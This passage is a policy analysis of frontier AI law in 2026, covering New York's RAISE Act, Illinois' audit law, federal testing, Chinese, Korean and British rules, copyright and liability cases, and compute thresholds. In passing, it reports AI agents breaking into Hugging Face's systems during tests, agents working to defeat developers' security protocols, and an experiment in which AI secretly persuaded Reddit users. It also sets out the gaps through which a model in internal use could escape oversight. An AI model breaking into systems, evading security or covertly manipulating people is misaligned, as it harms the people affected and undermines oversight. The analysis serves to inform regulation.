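Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended law closely tracks California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses the same definition of deployment, threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and revenue test as California's law. It also requires quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. New York must agree to any other schedule, whereas California lets the developer set it.

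New York's main addition is a requirement that applies earlier. A large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The requirement can therefore apply to a model that nobody outside the company will use. The statement must name the company, its main owners and its contacts, but need not list its models or their risks. The requirement creates a register of developers and does not give the state power to approve their training runs. The company must renew the statement every two years and pay a share of the office's costs, and the office can fine it $1,000 for each day without a valid filing.

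Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe it has. California allows 15 days but defines an incident the same way, so the shorter deadline would not have helped with an event like the Hugging Face break-in if the event did not meet that definition. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The office can also make further reporting rules, which could fill some of the gaps without a new statute.

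The RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York "to the extent" that they are doing academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium through which the state's universities share computing. A professor's start-up would not qualify. The wording also seems to exclude a university in another state that trained or ran a frontier model partly in New York. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that SB 53 has no such exemption. The difference probably matters little now, because few universities could afford a training run of this size.

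New York's final law is weaker than California's SB 53 on whistleblower protection. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that lawmakers dropped protections for whistleblowers and a requirement for outside audits. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report serious dangers or violations. These employees may be the only people who can tell the state about a problem with a model that has no outside users.

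### Illinois and the first compulsory audits

Illinois became the third state with a law of this kind when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but some duties start later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to file a disclosure statement from 2027, as in New York, and to have a published framework and independent audits from 2028. It sets no separate start date for transparency reports or summaries of internal use, so those duties presumably begin in 2027 too. In 2027, a developer may therefore have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require, although California already requires large developers to have one.

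Illinois changes one word in the definition of deployment. Giving someone access to a model does not count as deployment if the primary purpose is "researching, developing, or evaluating the frontier model". This exclusion applies to any researcher, whereas New York's exemption covers only certain academic institutions. A company probably wouldn't have to publish a transparency report if it shared a model with university scientists who want to study how it reasons. The exclusion probably doesn't cover a biologist who uses the model to study proteins, because that is research *with* the model rather than *on* it. It would also be difficult to argue that a public preview is primarily for "researching" the model, since most people who open a chatbot want help with something else.

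The more important difference is that a large developer must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it has complied with its duties on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. The auditor can read unredacted documents. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

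The audit covers the rules on internal use, so a model that the company never releases can come under outside review. But the auditor mainly decides whether the company followed the law and its own framework. An auditor could find full compliance with a framework whose danger thresholds are too high, and a yearly check will usually come too late to prevent an incident.

The Illinois legislation sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, as in New York. It also includes whistleblower protections like California's, and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Its rules on developers don't exempt universities.

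### Federal testing

The US federal government can test frontier models before release only if their developers agree. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) access to major new models before and after release. An executive order at the start of June 2026 kept this voluntary approach, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). A voluntary arrangement can begin at any stage, including during training, so it may cover a model before a statute would. But a company can decline, or hand over the model too late for the results to affect its plans.

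The government used export controls to force Claude Fable 5 off the market in June. These controls applied whether or not the model had passed a test.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in Congress in September 2025, would create a compulsory evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and require developers of advanced systems to hand over code, training data and weights on request. Kwon and Casper find a mismatch between the bill's duty to take part and its main sanction. The duty covers anyone developing such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce, which arguably includes a system that only automates a company's own research. The sanction is a ban on deploying a system that doesn't comply, but the bill defines deployment as giving access "outside the custody of the developer", so the ban would have little effect on a company that never planned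 to release a model.

On 2 June 2026, OpenAI proposed a US federal law that would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline the developer could go ahead. In an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan concludes that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a stricter scheme, modelled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. Both proposals centre on deployment, so a model that stays inside the lab might never be tested under either.

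In the same week as OpenAI's blueprint, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, from opposite parties, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Neither the draft nor the 2025 bill appears to have become law by early December 2026.

A federal law could also remove duties that already exist. OpenAI's blueprint would adopt the common features of the state laws nationally and then stop states from regulating the same risks. Khan warns that Congress could block state regulation quickly, while methods for measuring loss of control or AI's ability to improve itself may take years to develop. If that happened, the states might lose their quarterly summaries of internal use before any federal body could take over the oversight.

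### China, South Korea and Britain

China has the clearest threshold, which is public access. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. The exclusion doesn't depend on scientific purpose, so a company can use a powerful model throughout its internal operations without being subject to these rules.

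Once a service is public, the provider has duties that also cover its development, such as using lawfully obtained training data. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people also need a security assessment and a filing with the authorities. Public access is a sensible trigger for these rules because they were written mainly to control what the public sees, but it is poorly suited to the risk of a model escaping from a test, which can happen without public access.

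South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of systems above a computing threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and to have a way to monitor and respond to accidents. An accompanying decree sets the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, as in California. But the Act places its duties on AI businesses, which it defines as those that develop AI and provide it, or that use such AI to provide products or services. A company that kept a model entirely to itself would probably not meet that definition for that model. If it later offered the model to customers, the duty to manage risk throughout the system's life could make its earlier conduct relevant, much as under the EU's AI Act.

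No British statute requires developers to submit frontier models for safety tests. The government's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers, sometimes before release and sometimes after. Google, for example, gave it Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public launch. The Institute's technical work can be very good, as its findings on Mythos Preview and Fable 5 suggest, but developers still decide whether and when it gets a model.

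### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper studied laws and bills from 2025 and identified three gaps that can let a model in internal use escape oversight. The Illinois law, which passed later, closes only part of one gap.

First, the scope of these laws is unclear. California, New York and Illinois all require a framework to cover the decision to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but none of them defines the word, so in practice each developer will choose its own definition. "Extensively" could refer to how many employees use the model, how long they use it, or how much the company relies on its work. Twenty engineers who let a model rewrite the company's security software might matter more than a thousand employees who use it to draft emails.

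This ambiguity affects the quarterly summaries less because they are not limited to extensive use. But the laws don't define "internal use" either. Their definition of catastrophic risk lists development, storage, use and deployment separately, which suggests that "use" may not include every test during development. A company could therefore argue that it need not include an experiment like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in in a summary of internal use. The Chinese rules, by contrast, clearly exclude internal use.

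The second gap is that companies assess a model at fixed points while it keeps changing. Even without a release, a model may gain new tools, learn from the company's code and start working with other models. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day through February. By March the system may be much more capable, but the company doesn't have to disclose anything new before the next summary if it considers each change too small to matter. The Hugging Face episode lasted less than two months, from the first warnings in late May to OpenAI's discovery on 20 July, and would fit within a single reporting period.

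Maheshwari and colleagues recommend a new report for each substantially riskier internal model, which would be a better trigger. The state laws do not require this, but a company that chooses to include it in its framework would then have to comply.

The third gap is missing information. A regulator can usually demand documents only from a company it knows the law covers, but when a model has no customers, the company holds the facts that would show whether the law applies. Kwon and Casper call the federal bill the clearest case, since officials could request a model's weights but might not know the model existed. Officials in New York and Illinois will have registers that list which large developers to ask, but not what those developers are running, and California has no register.

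Even when a regulator knows whom to ask, it mostly receives summaries, without the test data needed to check them. Illinois' auditors should be able to verify more from 2028. The public will see less than regulators, because incident reports and internal-use summaries are confidential in all three states. The states will publish only anonymised, combined incident figures, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Governments have no general right even to a summary under Britain's voluntary system or the American federal one.

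### Duties and triggers compared

| Law or arrangement | Duty | Trigger | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Security, shutdown capability and a safety protocol | Before training starts | Covered |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Risk assessment and safeguards; no use or release if the risk is unreasonable | First use beyond training and evaluation, or release | Covered from the first real work |
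| California, New York and Illinois | Public transparency report | Access for third parties, except mainly to develop or evaluate the model (or, in Illinois, to research it) | Not covered |
| California, New York and Illinois | Confidential summary of risk assessments, from large developers | Every three months, or on another schedule | The subject of the duty |
| California, New York and Illinois | Incident report, within 15 days in California and 72 hours elsewhere | Discovery of a critical safety incident, or reasonable belief in one | Covered, but few incidents qualify |
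| New York and Illinois | Disclosure statement, from large developers | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, from 2027 | Covered, but the statement describes the company, not its models |
| Illinois | Independent audit of large developers | Every year from 2028 | Covered through the rules on frameworks and summaries |
| US federal testing agreements | Access for CAISI's testers | The developer's agreement | Only if the developer agrees |
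| US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Code, data and weights on request | Developing an advanced system for use in commerce | Arguably covered, but the main sanction applies only at release |
| China's generative AI measures | Lawful training data; for some services, a security assessment and filing | Offering a service to the public | Excluded |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Risk management throughout the system's life | Developing and providing a system above the computing threshold | Probably not covered if the company never provides the system |
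| Britain | No statutory duty to submit to safety tests | The developer's agreement | Only if the developer agrees |

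## Which legal rules change when research is sold?

A developer that sells the results of research can lose permission to copy other people's work and become liable for injuries. Selling can also remove the need for an ethics review. A university usually expects one before its staff experiment on people, while a company that tests a product on its own users usually doesn't need one. Most of these rules are older than today's frontier models and apply to small models as well as large ones, so they affect many developers that AI laws don't cover.

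### Permission to copy

Developers train models on text, images and sound that other people own, and copying a protected work normally requires the owner's permission. Many countries make an exception for text and data mining, which means using computers to find patterns or other information in works. The EU has two such exceptions, in Articles 3 and 4 of its 2019 copyright directive. The United States has no specific exception and relies on fair use, under which a court weighs the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market.

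| Rule | Who can copy | Does a commercial purpose matter? | Can the owner refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 3 | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Yes. The copying must be for scientific research | No |
| EU, Article 4 | Anyone with lawful access | No | Yes. For online works, the refusal must be machine-readable |
| Britain | Anyone with lawful access | Yes. The research must be non-commercial | No, not even by contract |
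| US fair use | Anyone | It counts against the user but does not decide the case | Not if a court finds the use fair |

British law deals most directly with research that later becomes a product. A researcher who made copies under the exception infringes copyright if they use them for another purpose or pass them to someone else without the owner's permission. A scientist who leaves a university to found a company therefore can't take the files along without that permission. In the US, moving from research to product might make little difference. The June 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic* depended more on how Anthropic got the books than on whether it sold the model. A federal judge found that training a commercial model on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not.

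### The LAION case

The best-known European dispute about the research exception involves a non-profit whose work companies use. Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, sued LAION, an association that publishes free datasets for training AI. In 2021 LAION took a list of image addresses from an American dataset, downloaded the images and used software to check whether each one matched its description. It then published the addresses and descriptions of the good matches, a total of 5.85 billion pairs. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), which reproduces a press release from Germany's Federal Court of Justice, notes that the dataset doesn't contain the images. Kneschke's complaint is about the copy LAION made for its check, which it downloaded from a stock photo agency whose website prohibited access by automated programs.

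The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim in September 2024, relying only on the research exception. It was inclined to think the agency had validly opted out of the general exception, so a company that had done the same thing might have lost.

The Higher Regional Court rejected Kneschke's appeal in December 2025 and held that both exceptions protected LAION. Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* explains that the agency had written its prohibition in ordinary language, and Kneschke had not proved that software could reliably read such a sentence in late 2021. The court considered the technology available when LAION made the copy, so the same sentence might be a valid opt-out today, since language models read website terms easily. If so, companies will find it harder to rely on the general exception, and the research exception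 will matter more to anyone who can claim it.

Kneschke also argued that LAION was too close to industry to count as a research organisation, citing members who worked for companies such as Google and Stability AI, computing power from outside, and a $5,000 payment for data access. Under German law, an organisation loses the exception if a company has decisive influence over it and preferential access to its results. The court found no proof of such influence. This test is hard to meet, because a company can pay for much of a project without formally controlling it.

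The case then went to the Federal Court of Justice, which heard it on 3 September 2026. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a copy but left open whether an exception justified it, according to the AFP report in Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*. Kneschke's lawyer said that comparing one image with one description was not data mining, because mining requires large amounts of data, while LAION's lawyer called it a textbook example of data mining.

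*Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (Preiss, 2026) reported that the judges seemed likely to refer the dispute to the EU's Court of Justice. The judges are due to announce their decision on 17 December, according to *Fotos für KI-Training* (Zeitgeistish, 2026). A referral could delay a final answer considerably.

### The charge of data laundering

Stability AI trained its image generator Stable Diffusion on images from LAION's dataset. In *AI Data Laundering* (2022), the writer and technologist Andy Baio called this route from academic work to commercial products "data laundering". He argued that companies avoid accountability, and possibly legal liability, by leaving data collection and training to non-commercial bodies. Baio thought infringement would be harder to prove if the copying took place in a non-commercial setting, according to a passage quoted in Nieman Lab's *What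 We're Reading* (2022).

The Hamburg appeal court reasoned that LAION does not become commercial by publishing its results openly, even though everyone, including companies, can use them. The exception would cover very little research if it were lost whenever a company might benefit, since companies read scientific papers too.

The reply clears LAION, but it doesn't fully answer Baio's question about who is responsible for the eventual product. The answer depends largely on what the non-profit hands over. If it hands over a list of links, a company that wants to train on the images has to download them itself and needs its own permission. In the EU it would probably rely on Article 4, and a photographer who has opted out since 2021 could refuse. The laundering would be much more effective if the non-profit also trained a model and published the weights, because a company could then build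 a product without ever copying a photograph.

A Munich court has made this second route riskier. In November 2025 it ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German music rights society, over song lyrics that ChatGPT's models had memorised. The court treated the memorised lyrics as copies inside the model, as Mondaq's *Munich Court Finds Copyright Infringement of Song Lyrics Memorised by ChatGPT* explains. According to the ruling's headnotes, published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), the Bavarian legal database, the general mining exception covers copying to assemble training data but not the training itself, and the operator is responsible for lyrics that the model reproduces in response to simple prompts.

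On this view, a company that offers a model containing memorised works could be liable even if a university had trained it. The ruling went to appeal and is hard to reconcile with the Hamburg appeal court's view that the exception extends to training generative AI. In July 2026 the Munich court went further, ordering another company not to copy certain songs without permission to train a music generator, even if the copying takes place in the United States (LG München I (2026)).

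### Licences that forbid commercial use

A developer can also set its own boundary between research and commercial use by licensing a model for research only, as Meta did with its first LLaMA models. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and other biological molecules, is a clearer example because its developers have their own drug business to protect.

In 2024, Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs first offered AlphaFold 3 only through a web server. Scientists objected that they could not reproduce the published results without the code or the weights, and DeepMind released both that November. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but scientists had to request the weights and needed an academic affiliation, according to a Nature report quoted in Human Progress' *AI Protein Prediction Tool AlphaFold3 Is Now More Open*. The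 terms list a wider group of eligible organisations, including journalistic and government bodies (The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024)). The request form, Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, leaves each decision to Google's "sole discretion".

These terms restrict both who can use the model and what they can use it for. A university chemist can study a protein with AlphaFold 3, but not on behalf of a pharmaceutical company. The limits also cover the model's output, so a start-up that obtained a predicted structure from a university would still face restrictions on using it, even if it had never had access to the weights. The licence is stricter in this respect than the copyright exceptions, since LAION's dataset was available to companies as soon as LAION published it.

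The restriction applies only to outsiders. Isomorphic Labs uses AlphaFold 3 to discover drugs, so the model is both a research tool for universities and a commercial asset for its owner. That seems fair if the alternative is no access at all, but the licence does little for safety, because a non-commercial user can do as much harm with a biological model as a paying customer. Google has kept the approach, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025) set similar limits for a newer model that interprets DNA.

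### Liability for defective software

The EU's new rules on defective products will apply to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, according to a summary by the European Parliament. They replace a 1985 directive that left unclear whether software was a product. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software is a product whether people install it or use it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

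Liability does not depend on fault. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. A court must presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. For example, a claimant would not have to explain the inner workings of a neural network.

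Labelling a model as research gives a company little protection under the directive, which covers free products supplied in the course of a commercial activity. That would normally include a free preview of a chatbot that the company hopes to sell. A warning alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a company cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person. A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

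Research matters more to one of the defences, under which a manufacturer can escape liability if the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time could not have revealed the defect. The manufacturer's own ignorance is irrelevant, so a lab cannot rely on having missed published work on how models fail. For software that the company can still update, the relevant period continues after the sale, and new findings can weaken the defence. EU countries can remove this defence for some types of product.

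Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. Uploading it to a public repository does not count as marketing it, but charging for it does, and so does supplying it in exchange for personal data that the supplier uses for more than security or compatibility.

Suppose a university group publishes a small medical model under an open licence, a company builds it into a paid app, and the app tells a patient to take a dangerous dose. The patient can claim against the company but not the university, even though the university introduced the defect. This places liability on the business that chose to sell the model and could have tested it first.

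The exemption requires a licence that lets people freely use, change and redistribute the software. AlphaFold 3's terms don't allow this, so its developers probably couldn't rely on the exemption. They could still argue that they had not supplied the weights commercially. A licence meant to limit a model to scientific use may give its developer a weaker legal defence than a fully open licence would.

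Internal use can also trigger liability, and the rules on this are clearer than the AI Act's. A manufacturer includes anyone who makes a product for their own use, and "putting into service" means a product's first use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. A lab that used an unreleased model in its Paris office might therefore be liable if the model injured someone. But a lab that had only tested the model outside the EU could defend itself by proving that it had neither marketed the model nor put it into service.

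The new directive would have done little for the victims of the summer's break-ins, even if it had already applied. Only people can claim, not companies, and only for death, injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, or the loss of data they don't use professionally. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, which matters for chatbots, but stolen code and pure financial loss don't count. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) similarly says that companies selling AI agents under their own brand will be liable for injuries an agent causes but not for money it loses. Hugging Face would have to rely on other laws, such as negligence law, which the directive leaves in place.

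The start date creates another gap, because models already on sale, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, remain under the 1985 rules until their developers substantially modify them. An update could count as a substantial modification if it increases the danger and changes the model's performance in a way the developer did not foresee in its first risk assessment. National governments must also pass laws to put the directive into effect. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) notes that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline.

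The European Commission had also proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022, but it withdrew them in 2025. The agent incidents revived the debate about who should pay for harm during tests. Jahangir (2026) discussed this debate with Brando Benifei, a negotiator of the AI Act, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. In October the Dutch Green politician Kim van Sparrentak called in the European Parliament for a liability law that would cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act was enough, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Van Sparrentak has the better argument on this point, because fines under the AI Act don't compensate people whose computers an escaped agent has damaged.

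### From Google's research to Character.AI

An American lawsuit tested whether the laboratory where a product's technology began can be held liable for harm from the product. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked at Google on LaMDA, a conversational language model that the company long kept as research. They left in 2021 and founded Character Technologies, whose app, Character.AI, lets users talk to invented characters. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old boy in Florida who had become attached to one of these characters, died by suicide. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google.

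Google rehired the founders and their research team in August 2024 and took a non-exclusive licence to the start-up's technology, according to TechSpot's *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai over Daenerys Targaryen chatbot's role*. The people and some of the rights had moved from a research laboratory to a consumer product and back in about three years.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's case to continue, including the claims for wrongful death, negligence and product liability. She dismissed the claims against Google's parent company, Alphabet, and a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress (MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025)). She accepted that product liability could apply to the app's design. The characters' words may have harmed the boy, but Garcia alleges that design defects made those conversations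 possible (Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* (2025)).

Google faced a claim as the maker of a component. According to *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, the judge relied on Garcia's allegations that the underlying model was invented and first built at Google, and that Google contributed intellectual property and took a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. Google objected that the complaint identified no Google component in the product. In Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Google said that the two companies were entirely separate and that it had not designed or managed any part of the app.

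At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that Google had supplied a component. Holding a laboratory liable merely because former employees used what they had learned there would be a large step, and could also expose universities whose graduates start companies. The allegation that Google helped to integrate its models is much stronger, because it concerns what Google did for the product rather than where the idea came from.

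In January 2026 Garcia and the companies told the court that they had agreed to settle on undisclosed terms, so no jury examined the evidence. The ruling does not bind other courts, but it is still a warning to developers that keeping a technology in research may not protect them if they later help someone else sell it.

### Experiments on people

Unlike copyright and liability law, research ethics rules often place more duties on a university researcher than on a company doing the same thing. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers used AI to post comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions, to measure how well AI could persuade. The comments appeared under 1,061 posts, and the team analyzed the 478 that remained after excluding deleted ones. A researcher checked each comment for harmful content, but nobody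 told the forum's users that they were arguing with AI.

The university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan, warned the researchers that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but the university said that the committee's decisions were not legally binding (404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the lead researcher received a warning when the experiment became public, although the university stood by its approval. Reddit banned the accounts and made legal demands, and the team decided not to publish its results.

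Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, says in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that people who take part in a study are providing a service, so researchers must tell them about the risks, even low ones. But people who know they are talking to an AI may argue differently, so researchers sometimes ask for consent without revealing every detail of the study and explain the rest afterwards. The Zurich team planned to tell the forum at the end, when it was too late for anyone to refuse to take part.

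When a company compares two versions of a chatbot on its own users, an independent committee seldom reviews whether the experiment is worth the risk. American federal rules on human research mostly cover work that the government funds or conducts. Data-protection and consumer laws still apply to a company's tests, but they don't usually require such a review. In 2012, for example, Facebook changed how many emotional posts 689,003 people saw, to see whether this affected the mood of their own posts. Researchers at Cornell University helped to analyse the results, but Cornell's review board decided that it did not need to assess the experiment because Facebook had run it for its own purposes.

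This resembles data laundering in reverse. LAION, a non-profit, relied on a permission meant for research to do work that companies could later use. Facebook ran the experiment itself, and university researchers could use the results without the review they would normally need for their own experiment. In both cases, each organisation could follow its own rules, yet the project as a whole was not held to one of those rules.

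Companies can fairly reply that they run thousands of harmless tests, such as moving a button, and that a small trial is safer than giving everyone an untested version. But a small trial can miss the harm, as OpenAI's did with its flattering GPT-4o update. An ethics committee might well have asked what constant flattery could do to someone in a mental health crisis. A reasonable rule would exempt routine product tests and require an independent review when a company deliberately tries to change users' beliefs, moods or attachment to a chatbot. The Zurich experiment would need a review under that rule whether a university or a company ran it.

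## At which stage should the main duties attach?

A government can make a developer's main duties begin when it releases a model, when it trains one, or when its own staff start to use one. It can also require permission at each step. The choice largely determines which accidents the rules can prevent and how much research they slow down. In one real test of the arguments, California's governor rejected duties that begin at training in 2024 but has since moved most of the way toward accepting them.

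### Release

If the main duties attach at release, a regulator can check whether a company met them without first finding out what it runs internally, because a launch is public and happens on a known date. Most of the people a model could harm also first encounter it at release. And waiting until then lets researchers try ideas, most of which fail, without writing a risk report on each one.

The best-known statement on this side is Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), which rejected a bill that would have imposed duties before training. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored where a system would operate, whether it would make critical decisions and whether it would handle sensitive data.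 It applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large model performed them. Finally, Newsom wanted rules based on evidence about how AI abilities were developing, and thought the bill did not meet that standard.

These are arguments against a threshold based on size, and not all of them support attaching the duties at release. A model that rewrites a lab's security software is being used in a high-risk setting whether or not anyone can buy it. But a rule based on setting can apply only once somebody uses the system, and in 2024 most people assumed that this meant use by customers.

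Newsom told a conference that the bill could have a "chilling effect on the industry", according to ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that it would harm American innovation. Fortune (2024) noted that Li's start-up had raised $230 million. This gave her an interest in the outcome, but it doesn't make her argument wrong.

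In response to the veto, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that if a developer may build an unsafe system and the law restricts only what people do with it, nobody can enforce the restriction on the users, let alone on the system. This problem is clearest when a model's weights are open. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told KQED that people were already trying to cause the harms it covered, such as shutting down an electric grid, and that the question was whether AI would make this easier.

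Someone who favours attaching duties at release can reply that breaking into computers is already illegal, and that duties at release can look back over a model's development, as the EU's do. But looking back works only for a company that intends to sell. A better reply is that governments should collect evidence first. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed. The paper defends California's current law, SB 53, as a way to collect that evidence by trusting companies to manage risks while giving the state means to verify their claims.

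This is a good reason to keep early duties light, but not to remove them entirely, because a developer that doesn't have to report an accident in testing gives the state no evidence about it. Roughly this happened in 2026, when the state said that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Wiener, who also wrote SB 53, said Newsom should have kept the original bill.

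In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules and revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, including the "kill switch" (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The recitals of the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) mention AI agents that worked to defeat their developers' security protocols. The recommendations that followed on 18 November go further. They would require independent testing "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment", and let the state cap the use of AI that designs its own successors and order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are still proposals, and Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation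 (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

The reversal doesn't show that the veto was unreasonable in 2024. Newsom asked for evidence, and two years later he had it. But some of that evidence came from organisations that had never agreed to take part and whose computers the models had broken into.

### Training

People who want duties to start at training point first to the weights, which thieves can steal as soon as a developer saves the first copy. The model can also do harm in its first serious test, and if the developer later publishes the weights, no one can recall them. It is also cheaper to install security controls and an off switch before a training run than to interrupt a run that has already cost a lot of money.

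Such an early rule is workable because a developer must book computing power, usually called compute, in advance. The total for a run is the number of chips, times the operations each could do per second, times the share of that speed the run achieves, times the seconds it lasts. For example, 20,000 chips that can each do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, running at 40% of full speed, together do 8 × 10<sup>18</sup> a second and need about 145 days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The developer knows this before the run starts. If it rents the chips, the owner of the data centre can work it out too, which gives a regulator a second source of information. SB 1047 would have used that source. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that the bill put obligations on compute providers and auditors, whereas SB 53 covers only developers.

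None of this requires anyone to judge how dangerous a model is, which for a long time looked like a strength. But on 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the same figure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), published the same day. The figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

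The laws in California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model by that same number, as SB 1047 did in part. Some of the most capable models of 2026 may therefore fall outside the definition. The word "most" in the statement leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought that the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, had exceeded the threshold. If so, Anthropic still counts as a frontier developer and must have a safety framework, but it may not have to publish a report on each smaller model. It publishes system cards anyway, but a less open company with equally efficient methods would not have to.

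According to IT之家, McCandlish also said that relying on the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. This is hard to check, since he said Anthropic does not know other developers' figures, and the reason the state gave concerned the kind of incident. His main point still holds, that compute measures the frontier less well than people expected because much of the recent progress has come from better algorithms.

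Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals. The change would help for a while. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take about 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> next year, 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> the year after and 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> the year after that. Lowering the threshold tenfold would then extend its usefulness by a little over two years, or less if progress is faster. A legislature that writes either number into a statute needs to let somebody revise it without passing a new statute.

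The same arithmetic is a problem for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. backslashN cites one plan under which developers could safely publish their algorithms, because only monitored clusters would be big enough to exploit them. If frontier models need much less compute than outsiders assumed, smaller clusters that nobody monitors become dangerous sooner.

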